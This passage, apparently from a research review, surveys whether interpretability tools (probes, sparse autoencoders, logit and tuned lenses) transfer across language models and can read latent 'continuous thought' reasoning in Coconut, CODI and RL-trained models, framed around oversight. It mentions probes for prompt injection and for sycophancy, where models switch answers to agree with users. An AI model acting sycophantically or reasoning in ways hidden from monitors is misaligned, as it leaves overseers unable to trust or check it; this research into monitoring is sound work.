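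Suppose two classes differ by (1, 2) in the target model, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A probe along (1, 2) separates them by 2.24 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.94. If the map shrinks the second coordinate sevenfold, the probe's effective direction becomes (1, 0.29). The separation falls to 1.51 standard deviations and the AUC to 0.86, although the information in the target model hasn't changed.

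The choice of sentences can matter more than their number. Alpman and Altun tested a mean-shift probe for prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to hijack a model) on an unfamiliar dataset. Its AUC was 0.78 with 600 sentences of encyclopedic prose, 0.85 with 5,000, and 0.89 with 600 samples of mixed prose, code, dialogue and other languages.

### Labels that depend on the model

Whether a model will give in to a user's opinion depends on the model, unlike whether a request is harmful. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict this sycophancy, labelling a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They used 12 ordered pairs of four models and only 32 different claims. The AUC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 on the target's own data to 0.62 after transfer, and that of mean-shift probes from 0.78 to 0.71.

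Part of the loss comes from differences in the models' behaviour rather than in their coordinates. On average, any two models behaved the same way on 78 percent of the prompts, so a probe that perfectly predicted one model would often be wrong about another. To measure this effect, Alpman and Altun kept each logistic probe on its own model's activations but scored it against the other model's behaviour. This lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.70. Mapping the probe to the other model lowered it further, to 0.62.

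By this measure, disagreement between the models caused 64 percent of the loss for logistic probes and 31 percent for mean-shift probes, though the split is very uncertain with so few models and claims. A better map could recover only the rest of the loss. This limits the method's use for oversight, where the aim is often to predict what a particular model will do.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder

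Transferring an SAE requires more from a map than transferring a probe does. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave some reason to expect that a linear map could work. They paired features that were active on the same tokens in two models' SAEs, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two feature spaces.

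Their main measure, SVCCA, keeps the directions in which each set of features varies most, finds linear combinations of them that correlate across the two sets, and averages the correlations. The average was 0.70 between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. A measure that compares the distances between features gave only 0.195, which was still far above chance. The features therefore seem to be related by a linear map that distorts distances.

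Lan and colleagues typically kept only about 20 percent of the feature pairs after removing features for punctuation and pairs with no top token in common, so the result describes the features that match best. As a control, they trained SAEs on a Pythia model with random weights. These SAEs had little in common with SAEs trained on the real model, so running the same text through any network isn't enough to produce the match.

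Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved the SAEs themselves. They trained two affine maps between a small model and a larger one from the same family:

up(h) = hP + p

down(h) = hQ + q

The training loss penalises errors in predicting the other model's activations, and also penalises failing to return to the starting point after a trip up and back down. To use the small model's SAE on the larger model, they map an activation down, run the SAE, and map its reconstruction up. All the added steps are affine, so they can be folded into the weights of a new SAE. In the notation used earlier, where f = ReLU(hE + c) and ĥ = fD + d, the new weights are

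E′ = QE, c′ = qE + c

D′ = DP, d′ = dP + p

Moving an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the unexplained variance from 0.21 to 0.42. One unavoidable cause is that activations have 2,304 dimensions in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, so the moved features can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. Moved SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. On a larger Pythia model, this reached an explained variance of about 90 percent with 30 to 50 percent less computation than training from scratch.

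### One dictionary for several models

Another option is to learn a common set of features from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same features. During training, the features computed from one model must also help reconstruct the other models' activations on the same text.

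The shared SAE explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, or 96.6 percent as much as four separate SAEs. Its features' activity correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as that of features from separate SAEs matched afterwards. Because the training rewards agreement, these results show that a common dictionary is possible, but not that one would arise without that reward.

Adding new models is a fairer test. Ognev and colleagues froze the shared features and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. On Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a different developer, this explained 101 percent as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. The figure for Qwen3.5-2B was 97 percent, even though three-quarters of its blocks use a different form of attention from the original four models. Using a linear map into the shared space instead of training a new encoder and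 decoder gave only 67 percent on Qwen3.5-2B.

The new encoder and decoder make this closer to refitting than to mapped transfer, but the features' labels carry over, which saves much of the work of interpreting them. Only 17 percent of features had a clear description in at least one model, though those descriptions usually worked in the others too. The features' roles in the computation were less similar. Scores for how strongly each feature influences the output had a correlation of 0.48 between models.

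### Two SAEs can differ on the same model

Before concluding that two models have different features, researchers need to know how much two SAEs differ on a single model. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair twice, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

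SAEs trained with different random seeds on one feed-forward network (MLP) in Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their 131,000 features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other. Many unshared features still had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

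If researchers trained one SAE on each of two models and 30 percent of the features matched, the models could differ greatly or be identical. The small share of pairs that Lan and colleagues kept is therefore weak evidence of a difference, although they used different matching rules. Overlap between SAEs trained on the same model was higher for smaller SAEs, for SAEs trained longer, and for those with an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active features. For a fair comparison, researchers would train several SAEs of the same kind on each model and test whether features match less often between models than within one.

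### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the hope for universal tools comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on the same statistical model of the world, even if the models have different architectures, learn from different data, or process images instead of text. If this is right, a model's origin should matter less as models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

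*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of this evidence comes from how researchers measure similarity. Measures such as CKA give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score rises as the activations have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they would seem to converge even if their representations were no more similar.

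To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that its activations no longer corresponded to the other model's, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend in CKA largely disappeared. Larger models were still more similar in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

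The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can remove the trend in CKA, which leaves global convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that part of the similarity comes from architecture. In its tests, CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. It accepts that models may converge on similar statistics but denies that this shows they represent a single underlying reality.

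Whether an interpretability tool transfers doesn't depend directly on either version of the hypothesis. Two models could have the same neighbourhoods even if one space were a bent copy of the other, and a single linear map between them would then fail. A probe could transfer even between spaces that are quite different overall, because it only needs the mapping to preserve one usable direction. So direct tests of transfer are better evidence about the tools than any overall similarity score.

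### Separate histories but similar text

Separate pretraining breaks frozen tools, so origin matters in that sense. But maps and new encoders restored much of what the tools could do, so the models differed mainly in the coordinates they use to represent features, rather than in the features themselves. Shared starting weights explain why a frozen tool often works on a model's descendants, but models can learn similar features without them. This fits the weak version of the convergence idea, in which models learn similar algorithms but encode them differently.

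The results are much weaker evidence about models trained in unusual ways. All these models learned to predict human text, much of it probably similar, so their resemblance could be due to the data, the objective or both. None of them learned to reason in vectors or developed its representations through reinforcement learning alone.

Mapped transfer to a model with latent thoughts would also be difficult in practice, because Procrustes requires matching rows in X and Y. A latent thought takes the place of a word, so a model that reasons in text may have no corresponding activation. Researchers could fit the map on ordinary words and then apply it to the latent thoughts, but the two kinds of activation may not have the same coordinates, even within one model.

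## Can latent thoughts distilled from written reasoning be read?

Latent thoughts can be translated into words only if the two correspond in some way, and the best-known latent-reasoning methods create this correspondence by training on written solutions. On arithmetic problems, researchers can often use the logit lens to read intermediate results from models trained this way, and changing the latent thoughts can change the answer. But most of these models are small, the readings get worse on longer problems, and on some tasks the models barely use their latent thoughts.

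### How Coconut replaces written steps

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A model that reasons in writing turns its last activation into a token, looks up that token's starting vector, and takes the vector as its next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the last activation straight back in. With *k* latent thoughts, the model's inputs are

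e(question), e(start), h₁, h₂, …, hₖ, e(end), e(answer)

Here e gives a token's starting vector, and the "start" and "end" markers switch latent reasoning on and off. The first thought h₁ is the last activation at the start marker, h₂ is the last activation at h₁, and so on.

The model learns to do this in stages. Suppose a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 people. With two latent thoughts for each written step, which is the setting Hao and colleagues used for maths, training on this problem would go as follows:

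| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24, answer 24 |
| 1 | two thoughts, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24, answer 24 |
| 2 | four thoughts, 8 + 16 = 24, answer 24 |
| 3 | six thoughts, answer 24 |

At each stage, the loss covers only the text that remains after the thoughts. In stage 1, the two thoughts must help the model write "8 × 2 = 16", which is much easier if they contain the number 8. But the loss doesn't require them to reproduce the deleted step, so the model can store the 8 in any form that later layers can use.

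GPT-2 with Coconut solved 34.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-2 solved 42.9 percent with written reasoning and 16.5 percent when it answered directly.

### How CODI ties its thoughts to text

CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, has no stages. It trains the written and latent modes together and matches their activations just before the answer. Shen and colleagues chose that position because they expect written steps to affect it mainly by adding a shift:

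h(with written steps) ≈ h(without them) + shift

If the latent thoughts produce the same shift, they can replace the written steps. The derivation leaves out the softmax in the attention layers, so it is more a motivation than a proof. But GPT-2 solved 43.7 percent of GSM8K problems with CODI, nearly matching the 44.1 percent it solved with written reasoning.

Shen and colleagues delete the last step from the written solutions because the network could otherwise copy the answer from it. Keeping that step lowered accuracy to 31.7 percent. For the team problem, the written mode would train on the steps that give 8 and 16 but not the one that gives 24. If a lens found 8 and 16 in the thoughts but not 24, its results would match the training data.

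The architecture may also help make the thoughts readable. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the base models in most of these experiments, use the same matrix for tokens' starting vectors and for the unembedding. If a latent thought points towards that matrix's column for "8", feeding it back in is similar to feeding in the token "8". Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, and report that latent reasoning worked much better in models that share the matrix. The argument is weaker for CODI, which passes each thought through a small network before feeding it back.

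Shen and colleagues applied the unembedding to CODI's latent thoughts on problems it had answered correctly. The top five tokens included the correct intermediate results for 97.1 percent of problems with one intermediate result, 83.9 percent with two and 75.0 percent with three. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write only the kind of content they could decode, such as "20, 7, 27", before its answer. This model solved 34.0 percent of the problems, or 35.7 percent when the text also included the operators. CODI itself solved 43.7 percent, so its thoughts probably contain useful information that the unembedding doesn't reveal.

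### Intermediate results in a one-billion-parameter model

The researchers who proposed the origin hypothesis based it on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They first checked whether its latent thoughts were useful. Comparing CODI with a model that had never seen written solutions would be unfair, because CODI also learns from those solutions. They therefore trained one model to answer in all three ways:

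| Test | Direct answer | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Latent reasoning helped on the three maths tests but not on common-sense questions. The gain on GSM8K was about 5 points, much smaller than the 25 points Shen and colleagues found for the same base model by comparing it with a separately trained model.

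The researchers then wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, which gave about 1,000 prompts, including the team problem. On that problem, the logit lens showed 8 on the third latent thought and 16 on the fifth. Across all the prompts, the first and second intermediate results had high probabilities at those two positions, even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer did not appear, as expected given the deleted last step. Most of the lens's other readings had low probabilities and made little sense.

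The researchers tested whether the model used these values by replacing one latent thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other prompts. Accuracy did not change when the other prompts had the same intermediate results, but it fell notably when they had different ones and the replaced thought was the third or fifth. Replacing the last two thoughts with random vectors made no difference, so the model seems to have stopped using its latent thoughts by then.

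A fall in accuracy could just mean that the replacement had disrupted the model, so the researchers also checked whether the answer changed to match the new value. If the fifth thought in the team problem held 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still less than half the time. That is understandable, because the prompt still contained the original numbers and the model can partly work out the answer from the prompt alone.

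The last experiment removed that route by averaging the prompt's activations over 50 versions of each template with different numbers, which kept the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with about 55 percent on intact prompts. Thoughts averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate results worked equally well, but thoughts with different results didn't help. So the useful content of these thoughts seems to be mostly the two numbers the lens had shown.

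This is the best causal evidence that a standard tool can read latent thoughts correctly. But every problem had the same number of steps, which made it easy to know where to look, and all the intermediate results were numbers.

### Searching for whole solutions

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether such results hold more widely. They applied Coconut and CODI to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and trained each combination on maths problems and two sets of logic puzzles. Every model had six latent thoughts.

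For the maths problems, they wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. In the team problem, it first checks that 24 is among the ten most likely tokens at the answer position. The last step is 8 + 16 = 24, so it next looks for 8 and 16 among the top ten tokens at the latent thoughts. It then looks for the numbers that produce 16 (8 and 2) and 8 (3 and 5), always at an earlier position than their result. The search succeeds only if it finds every step. In a more lenient version, numbers in the question also count as found.

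| Model | Correct answers, strict search | Correct answers, lenient search |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

The gap is large for the other three models because their thoughts generally contain results but not the numbers used to compute them. The models can get those numbers from the question, so copying them into the thoughts would be largely redundant, and their absence isn't necessarily a failure of the lens.

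The search checks ten tokens for each thought, so it has many chances to succeed by luck. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions taken from other problems of the same length. They found at least one only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so luck explains little of the result. Many failures came from the search itself, which could not, for example, detect numbers made of several tokens or valid solutions missing from its list.

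For wrong answers, the lenient search found a correct solution 24 to 36 percent of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that readability could therefore indicate whether an answer is right. But part of the gap comes from the search's first check, which is whether the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. Correct answers pass automatically, while only 46.5 to 56 percent of wrong ones pass. Among the wrong answers that passed, the search must have found a solution for roughly 43 to 77 percent, which overlaps with the range for correct answers. In these cases the model often held both right and wrong steps, and the wrong ones were stronger.

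### Checking a reading without a reference solution

An overseer usually doesn't have a reference solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, treats the most likely whole number at each latent thought as the result of a step. It then lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced that number, and tests them by changing the question.

One problem involved a boy with 22 medals and a friend with 5 fewer, and the lens read 17 at one of the thoughts. Two possible explanations were 22 − 5 and, because the question also contained a 10, 5 + 22 − 10. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then changed the 5 to a 6, which would give 16 under the first explanation and 18 under the second. The lens read 16. The first explanation passed all three such tests, while the second passed only one.

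For Coconut on GPT-2, this method found a complete solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three tests, and for 67 percent when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. It was up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2, but CODI's results differed little between the two base models.

These tests are stronger evidence than a plain reading because they show that the number at a thought depends on the question in the way the proposed step predicts. They don't show that the model then uses that number, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no such claim. The method also requires a small set of known operations, and numbers that are all different and one token long. These requirements left 460 of the 1,319 test problems. The method would be hard to apply to reasoning about plans or intentions, where nobody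 can list the possible steps in advance.

### Latent thoughts that the model doesn't need

In the logic puzzles, the model must decide whether something belongs to a category, given a long list of statements such as "every lorpus is a wumpus". Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut solves them by exploring several paths at once. In one example, the probabilities were spread over several categories after the first thought and concentrated on fewer after the second.

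Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by ending the latent reasoning early. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent thoughts as with all six. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps before their answers settled. Replacing every latent thought with its average over many puzzles changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The category that looked like the most promising path after the first thought was usually just the final answer.

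One of the two sets of puzzles also has a shortcut that solves every puzzle in it. At each step, a model can move to whichever category is listed as belonging to the most other categories, which amounts to counting how often each name appears. Whether models trained from scratch search in their latent thoughts is a separate question.

On maths, the latent thoughts clearly mattered, since replacing them with averages lowered accuracy by 25 to 32 points in three of the models and by 5.8 points in Coconut on Llama. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer in all three ways, latent reasoning had no consistent advantage over answering directly. The difference ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9. The loss was for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, which had gained about 5 points in the earlier experiment. A model trained only to reason in latent thoughts may depend on them even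 if it could have learned to answer without them.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) is more pessimistic about Coconut. It reports that perturbing latent thoughts has little effect on the model's answers, and that the thoughts lie far from the vectors for ordinary words. It concludes that they act as placeholders and remain hard to interpret. The small effect of perturbations is consistent with the results on logic puzzles, but the distance is weak evidence about whether the thoughts can be read. The logit lens depends on which column of the unembedding matrix a vector points toward, not on how close it is. In the toy model with "8" at (1, 0), an activation of (10, 0) is nine units away from "8", and the logit lens still gives "8" a probability of more than 0.99.

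### What happens as the chain gets longer

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, starts with s₁ = x₁, and computes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 9 and 4, the intermediate state is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the answer is 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which leaves 7. Liang and Pan trained CODI on this task with a transformer of only three layers.

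In this two-step version, the logit lens gave the intermediate state an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at each of the six latent thoughts, and linear probes read it almost perfectly. The model copied the last input directly to the answer position, bypassing the latent thoughts, and combined it there with the intermediate state.

Liang and Pan also swapped activations between pairs of prompts that had the same last input but different intermediate states. Swapping at the first latent thought produced the other prompt's answer 80 percent of the time, and swapping at the second did so 72 percent of the time. The rate fell to 0.5 percent at the fifth and zero at the sixth, even though the lens could still read the state there. The answer position reads the state mainly from the first four thoughts, so changing a late copy has almost no effect. An overseer who edited only the most readable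 copy could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the state.

The readings changed as the chain got longer:

| Task | Intermediate states that the lens can read |
|---|---|
| Two steps | The only one |
| Three steps | Both, in most training runs |
| Four to 31 steps | Usually the last one or two |
| Long chains with a prime number in place of 50 | None, and accuracy drops sharply |

Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts did not bring back the earlier states. Liang and Pan couldn't find them with newly trained linear probes either, so a mismatch in coordinates is unlikely to be the reason. The model seems to have stopped computing most of the steps.

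Liang and Pan explain this with arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 sends both 3 and 8 to 30, since 8 × 10 = 80 leaves 30 after division by 50. After this step, whether the earlier state was 3 or 8 no longer affects the answer. Multiplying by x merges states in this way whenever x and 50 have a common factor, which is true of 29 of the 49 possible inputs. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few steps, and a model can do well by tracking only those. This shortcut fails when the divisor is a prime such as 41, because no multiplication merges states and every earlier input still affects the answer. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task without modular arithmetic, where they directly controlled how many steps merged states.

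Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results also got worse as problems got longer. For CODI on GPT-2, their search found a solution for 85 percent of correctly answered two-step problems but only 20 percent of five-step ones. Liang and Pan's work suggests that, apart from the limits of the search, this may be because the model doesn't follow the written solution on longer problems. If so, a tool could work properly and still show only part of a solution.

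### Rebuilding written steps with a linear map

Chang and colleagues trained Coconut and CODI versions of three larger models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They also tried something close to mapped transfer. To get matching pairs, they divided the latent thoughts into blocks, assigned each block to a written step by a rule of thumb, and averaged the thoughts in each block. They then fitted a linear map from that average to the model's last-layer activation at the end of the written step, using 1,000 GSM8K problems.

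The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 compared with using no map. Chang and colleagues conclude that written steps can be reconstructed from latent thoughts with high fidelity. But the map reconstructs activations, not text, and "no map" is a weak baseline. Activations at the ends of written steps probably share a large component, and a map could gain much of the 0.61 by learning that component and nothing about the individual problem. The map could also overfit, because a linear map between activations with 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries. A better control would pair each thought with a step from a different problem and measure how much the similarity falls.

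Another test applied the unembedding to the averaged thoughts, and the top token matched the written step 38 percent of the time. This test is more informative because a match requires the content to be right.

The causal evidence is weaker than in the smaller models. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Moving one problem's thoughts into another changed 2.5 percent of answers, while doing the same with written reasoning changed 95 percent. Shifting thoughts towards the activations the map predicted raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points on every maths test. That gain is consistent with the map having captured something real, but it is too small to show that the thoughts encode the written steps faithfully.

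### Tuned lenses on latent thoughts

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from an earlier layer, but the model produces no output at a latent thought. Hao and colleagues point out that Coconut's distribution over next tokens is undefined during latent reasoning, although one can still compute it to inspect the model. A tuned lens fitted on latent thoughts is therefore trained to predict what the logit lens would show at the last layer. It could give that reading at earlier layers, but there is no independent target to correct it.

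The only direct tests seem to be some small, informal experiments on the public CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. A lens fitted on ordinary tokens from 500 GSM8K problems gave sensible readings on latent thoughts, and it revealed intermediate results more often than lenses fitted on the latent thoughts themselves. But a lens fitted on latent thoughts failed on ordinary activations.

A shortage of data would explain this asymmetry more simply than a difference in coordinates between thoughts and words. If the coordinates differed, the text-trained lens should have failed too. With six thoughts per problem, 500 problems would give only 3,000 latent activations, while the lens has about 4 million weights to fit in each layer. Lenses fitted on different subsets of the thoughts also gave quite different readings, as one would expect if they were overfitting.

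The experimenter also reported that the text-trained lens revealed the final answer to the team problem, which the logit lens had missed. But the text-trained lens showed 10, the sum of the three numbers in the question, and the correct answer is 24. Without an intervention, we can't tell whether the model was about to answer 10 or the lens produced a plausible number that played no part in the reasoning. The more useful result is that intermediate numbers appeared most often at the thoughts numbered 2 and 4. The numbering starts at zero, so these are probably the third and fifth thoughts, where the patching experiments had located the same values.

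### Sparse autoencoders on latent thoughts

No published study appears to fit an SAE to the latent thoughts of a trained Coconut or CODI model, or to apply an SAE trained on the base model to those thoughts. Work on SAEs and reasoning has mostly used models that reason in words. For example, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses one SAE to compare the features active when a model makes a prediction with those active during its written reasoning.

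*Beyond Dense States* (2026) comes closest, but it changes the model instead of analysing an existing one. The paper argues that single coordinates of a latent thought have no clear meaning in Coconut and CODI because every coordinate is active at once. Its design restricts each latent step to a small number of active features. If those features are readable, this would show developers can build more transparent latent reasoning, but not that SAEs work on dense latent thoughts like those in Coconut and CODI.

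The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could apply an SAE trained on Llama-3.2-1B to CODI's latent thoughts and ordinary tokens, and compare the unexplained variance. If the SAE did much worse on the latent thoughts, they could fine-tune it on those. CODI's maths training set has 385,620 problems, which would give about 2.3 million latent thoughts. That is close to the 2.5 million tokens that were enough to repair a base SAE for Qwen's chat model, although thoughts about school arithmetic are much less varied than chat.

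### Removing the written reasoning

All these models learned from written solutions, so their readable thoughts fit the origin hypothesis but don't test it. A few experiments that removed some of the written reasoning come closer to testing it.

Shen and colleagues tried a version of CODI in which a separate, fixed network wrote the solutions. The network that reasoned in latent thoughts was still trained to match the fixed network's activation before the answer, but was not trained to write solutions itself. Its accuracy fell from 43.7 to 27.1 percent, and its thoughts no longer decoded into anything meaningful. When they also trained it to write solutions, accuracy recovered to 42.2 percent.

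Liang and Pan got a similar result on chains of 31 steps. When they stopped matching the two modes' activations but kept training the model to write out the steps, the last intermediate states remained readable. When they removed both, those states were no longer readable. This suggests that learning to write the steps does more than matching activations to make the thoughts readable. It also suggests that pretraining on ordinary text isn't essential, since their three-layer model seems to have learned only this task.

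These results favour the origin hypothesis, but a model trained without written reasoning may not reason in its latent thoughts at all, which would leave nothing to read. For example, when Hao and colleagues trained Coconut only on questions, latent thoughts and answers, skipping the stages that include written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K was 14.4 percent, slightly below the 16.5 percent for answering directly.

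Shen and colleagues' altered model still scored 27.1 percent, well above the 19.1 percent of a model trained to answer directly. Its unreadable thoughts may have contributed to this gain, or the gain may have come from the training itself, as much of CODI's apparent advantage did in the three-way comparisons. Replacing the thoughts with averages would show whether the model relied on them. If it did, a tuned lens or a newly trained probe could show whether the intermediate results were still there in different coordinates.

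## What if reinforcement learning shaped the representations without written examples?

Cywinski and colleagues expected alien representations from models that learn latent reasoning by reward alone. Three kinds of training roughly fit that description. Developers can take a model pretrained on text and directly reward its latent thoughts. They can first distil written reasoning into latent thoughts and then apply reinforcement learning. Or they can start from random weights and train on reward only. Only the third kind keeps language out of training, and its clearest examples are networks that play games.

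### Rewarding mixtures of words

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so the attempts have to differ. In written reasoning, the random choice of tokens makes them differ. A latent thought usually involves no random choice, so the same prompt produces the same vector. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) describes this as a limit on how well reinforcement learning can improve models that reason this way.

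Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding noise. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, as usual. But instead of picking one token, it averages all the tokens' starting vectors, weighted by probability, and adds random noise:

x = Σ p(token) e(token) + noise

Suppose "8" is (1, 0) and "9" is (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The clean mixture is (0.7, 0.3), and the noise might turn it into (0.8, 0.1). If this attempt gets a higher reward than the other attempts at the same problem, training moves the clean mixture towards (0.8, 0.1), giving "8" more weight. If it gets a lower reward, training moves the clean mixture away from (0.8, 0.1).

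The reward depends only on the final answer, and the model never sees a written solution during this training. Butt and colleagues applied the method to Llama and Qwen chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 512 thoughts per problem. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 71.4 to 77.2 percent, about the same score as with ordinary reinforcement learning on written reasoning (75.9 percent).

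They don't study what individual thoughts contain, apart from measuring how uncertain the model is at each step. But they do decode the thoughts to know when to stop, taking the most likely token at each step and ending the reasoning when this "shadow" text reaches "The final answer is:". If the text never reaches that phrase, a length limit ends the reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that the shadow text stayed meaningful.

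A better clue is that the trained models did best when they went back to reasoning in words. The Llama model that scored 77.2 percent with written reasoning scored 74.5 percent when it reasoned in mixtures without noise. So to solve these problems, the model didn't need anything the mixtures contained beyond ordinary words.

*Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the reward more informative by sampling several answers after each complete series of thoughts and averaging their rewards. This helps because a good thought can still lead to a wrong answer by bad luck. Suppose one series leads to a correct answer 75 percent of the time and another 25 percent. With one answer from each, the two would tie in 37.5 percent of comparisons and the worse one would win in 6 percent. Averaging over four answers makes both outcomes less common. The method adds noise to the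 token scores before the softmax, which varies the weights in the mixture.

With two series of thoughts and four answers for each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 84.5 percent of GSM8K problems. A version that used ordinary tokens instead of mixtures solved 83.2 percent. On a harder maths test, the model solved 58.4 percent with mixtures and 54.6 percent with ordinary tokens. The mixtures seem to help somewhat, but these experiments measure accuracy and the quality of the reward estimates, not what the thoughts mean.

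Neither method is a good test of whether rewards produce alien thoughts, because both build each thought by mixing the vectors of vocabulary tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) points out that a mixture without added noise always lies within the region spanned by the model's token vectors, and suggests that this is why models can process such mixtures without extra training. At the last layer, the logit lens just returns the mixture's weights. A model could still learn a code in which a mixture of 0.7 "8" and 0.3 "9" meant something unrelated to either number. The lens would still be correct to list those two tokens, and only an intervention could show that their usual meaning was misleading.

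### Reinforcement learning after latent distillation

Coconut's thoughts are less restricted, because the model feeds back its last activation without turning it into a mixture of tokens. They also have no probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) computed the GRPO loss only on the text after the thoughts, which did not measurably improve a Coconut-style version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also trained a second model to predict the reward from each thought and adjusted the thoughts to raise that prediction, but the training was unstable. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) introduces variation by randomly switching off parts of the network, and raised a Coconut model's accuracy on GSM8K from 27.3 to 29.0 percent.

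In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) found a larger effect in chess and tested whether the latent thoughts contributed to it. Kshirsagar fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations, then replaced the first two sections of each explanation with four latent thoughts, following Coconut's method. Kshirsagar then trained the model for 150 steps with GRPO. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate received a reward of −1, and a legal move received a higher reward the closer it came to the best move according to the chess program Stockfish.

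After reinforcement learning, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 in 100 positions to none. The model found the best move about 10 percent of the time both before and after.

Kshirsagar then interfered with the four thoughts in the same ways before and after reinforcement learning, and later repeated the tests on the final model with 1,000 positions:

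| What fills the four thought positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

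(The final model scored 58 percent instead of 61 in this set of tests, which Kshirsagar attributes to small numerical differences between runs.)

Neither version of the model relied on the content of its thoughts, since random vectors worked about as well as real ones. Performance collapsed when zeros replaced the thoughts, but the model had never been given an all-zero input, so this shows only that such an input breaks it. Removing the thoughts is a fairer test of whether the model needs them, and doing so lowered the final model's score by only 2 percentage points.

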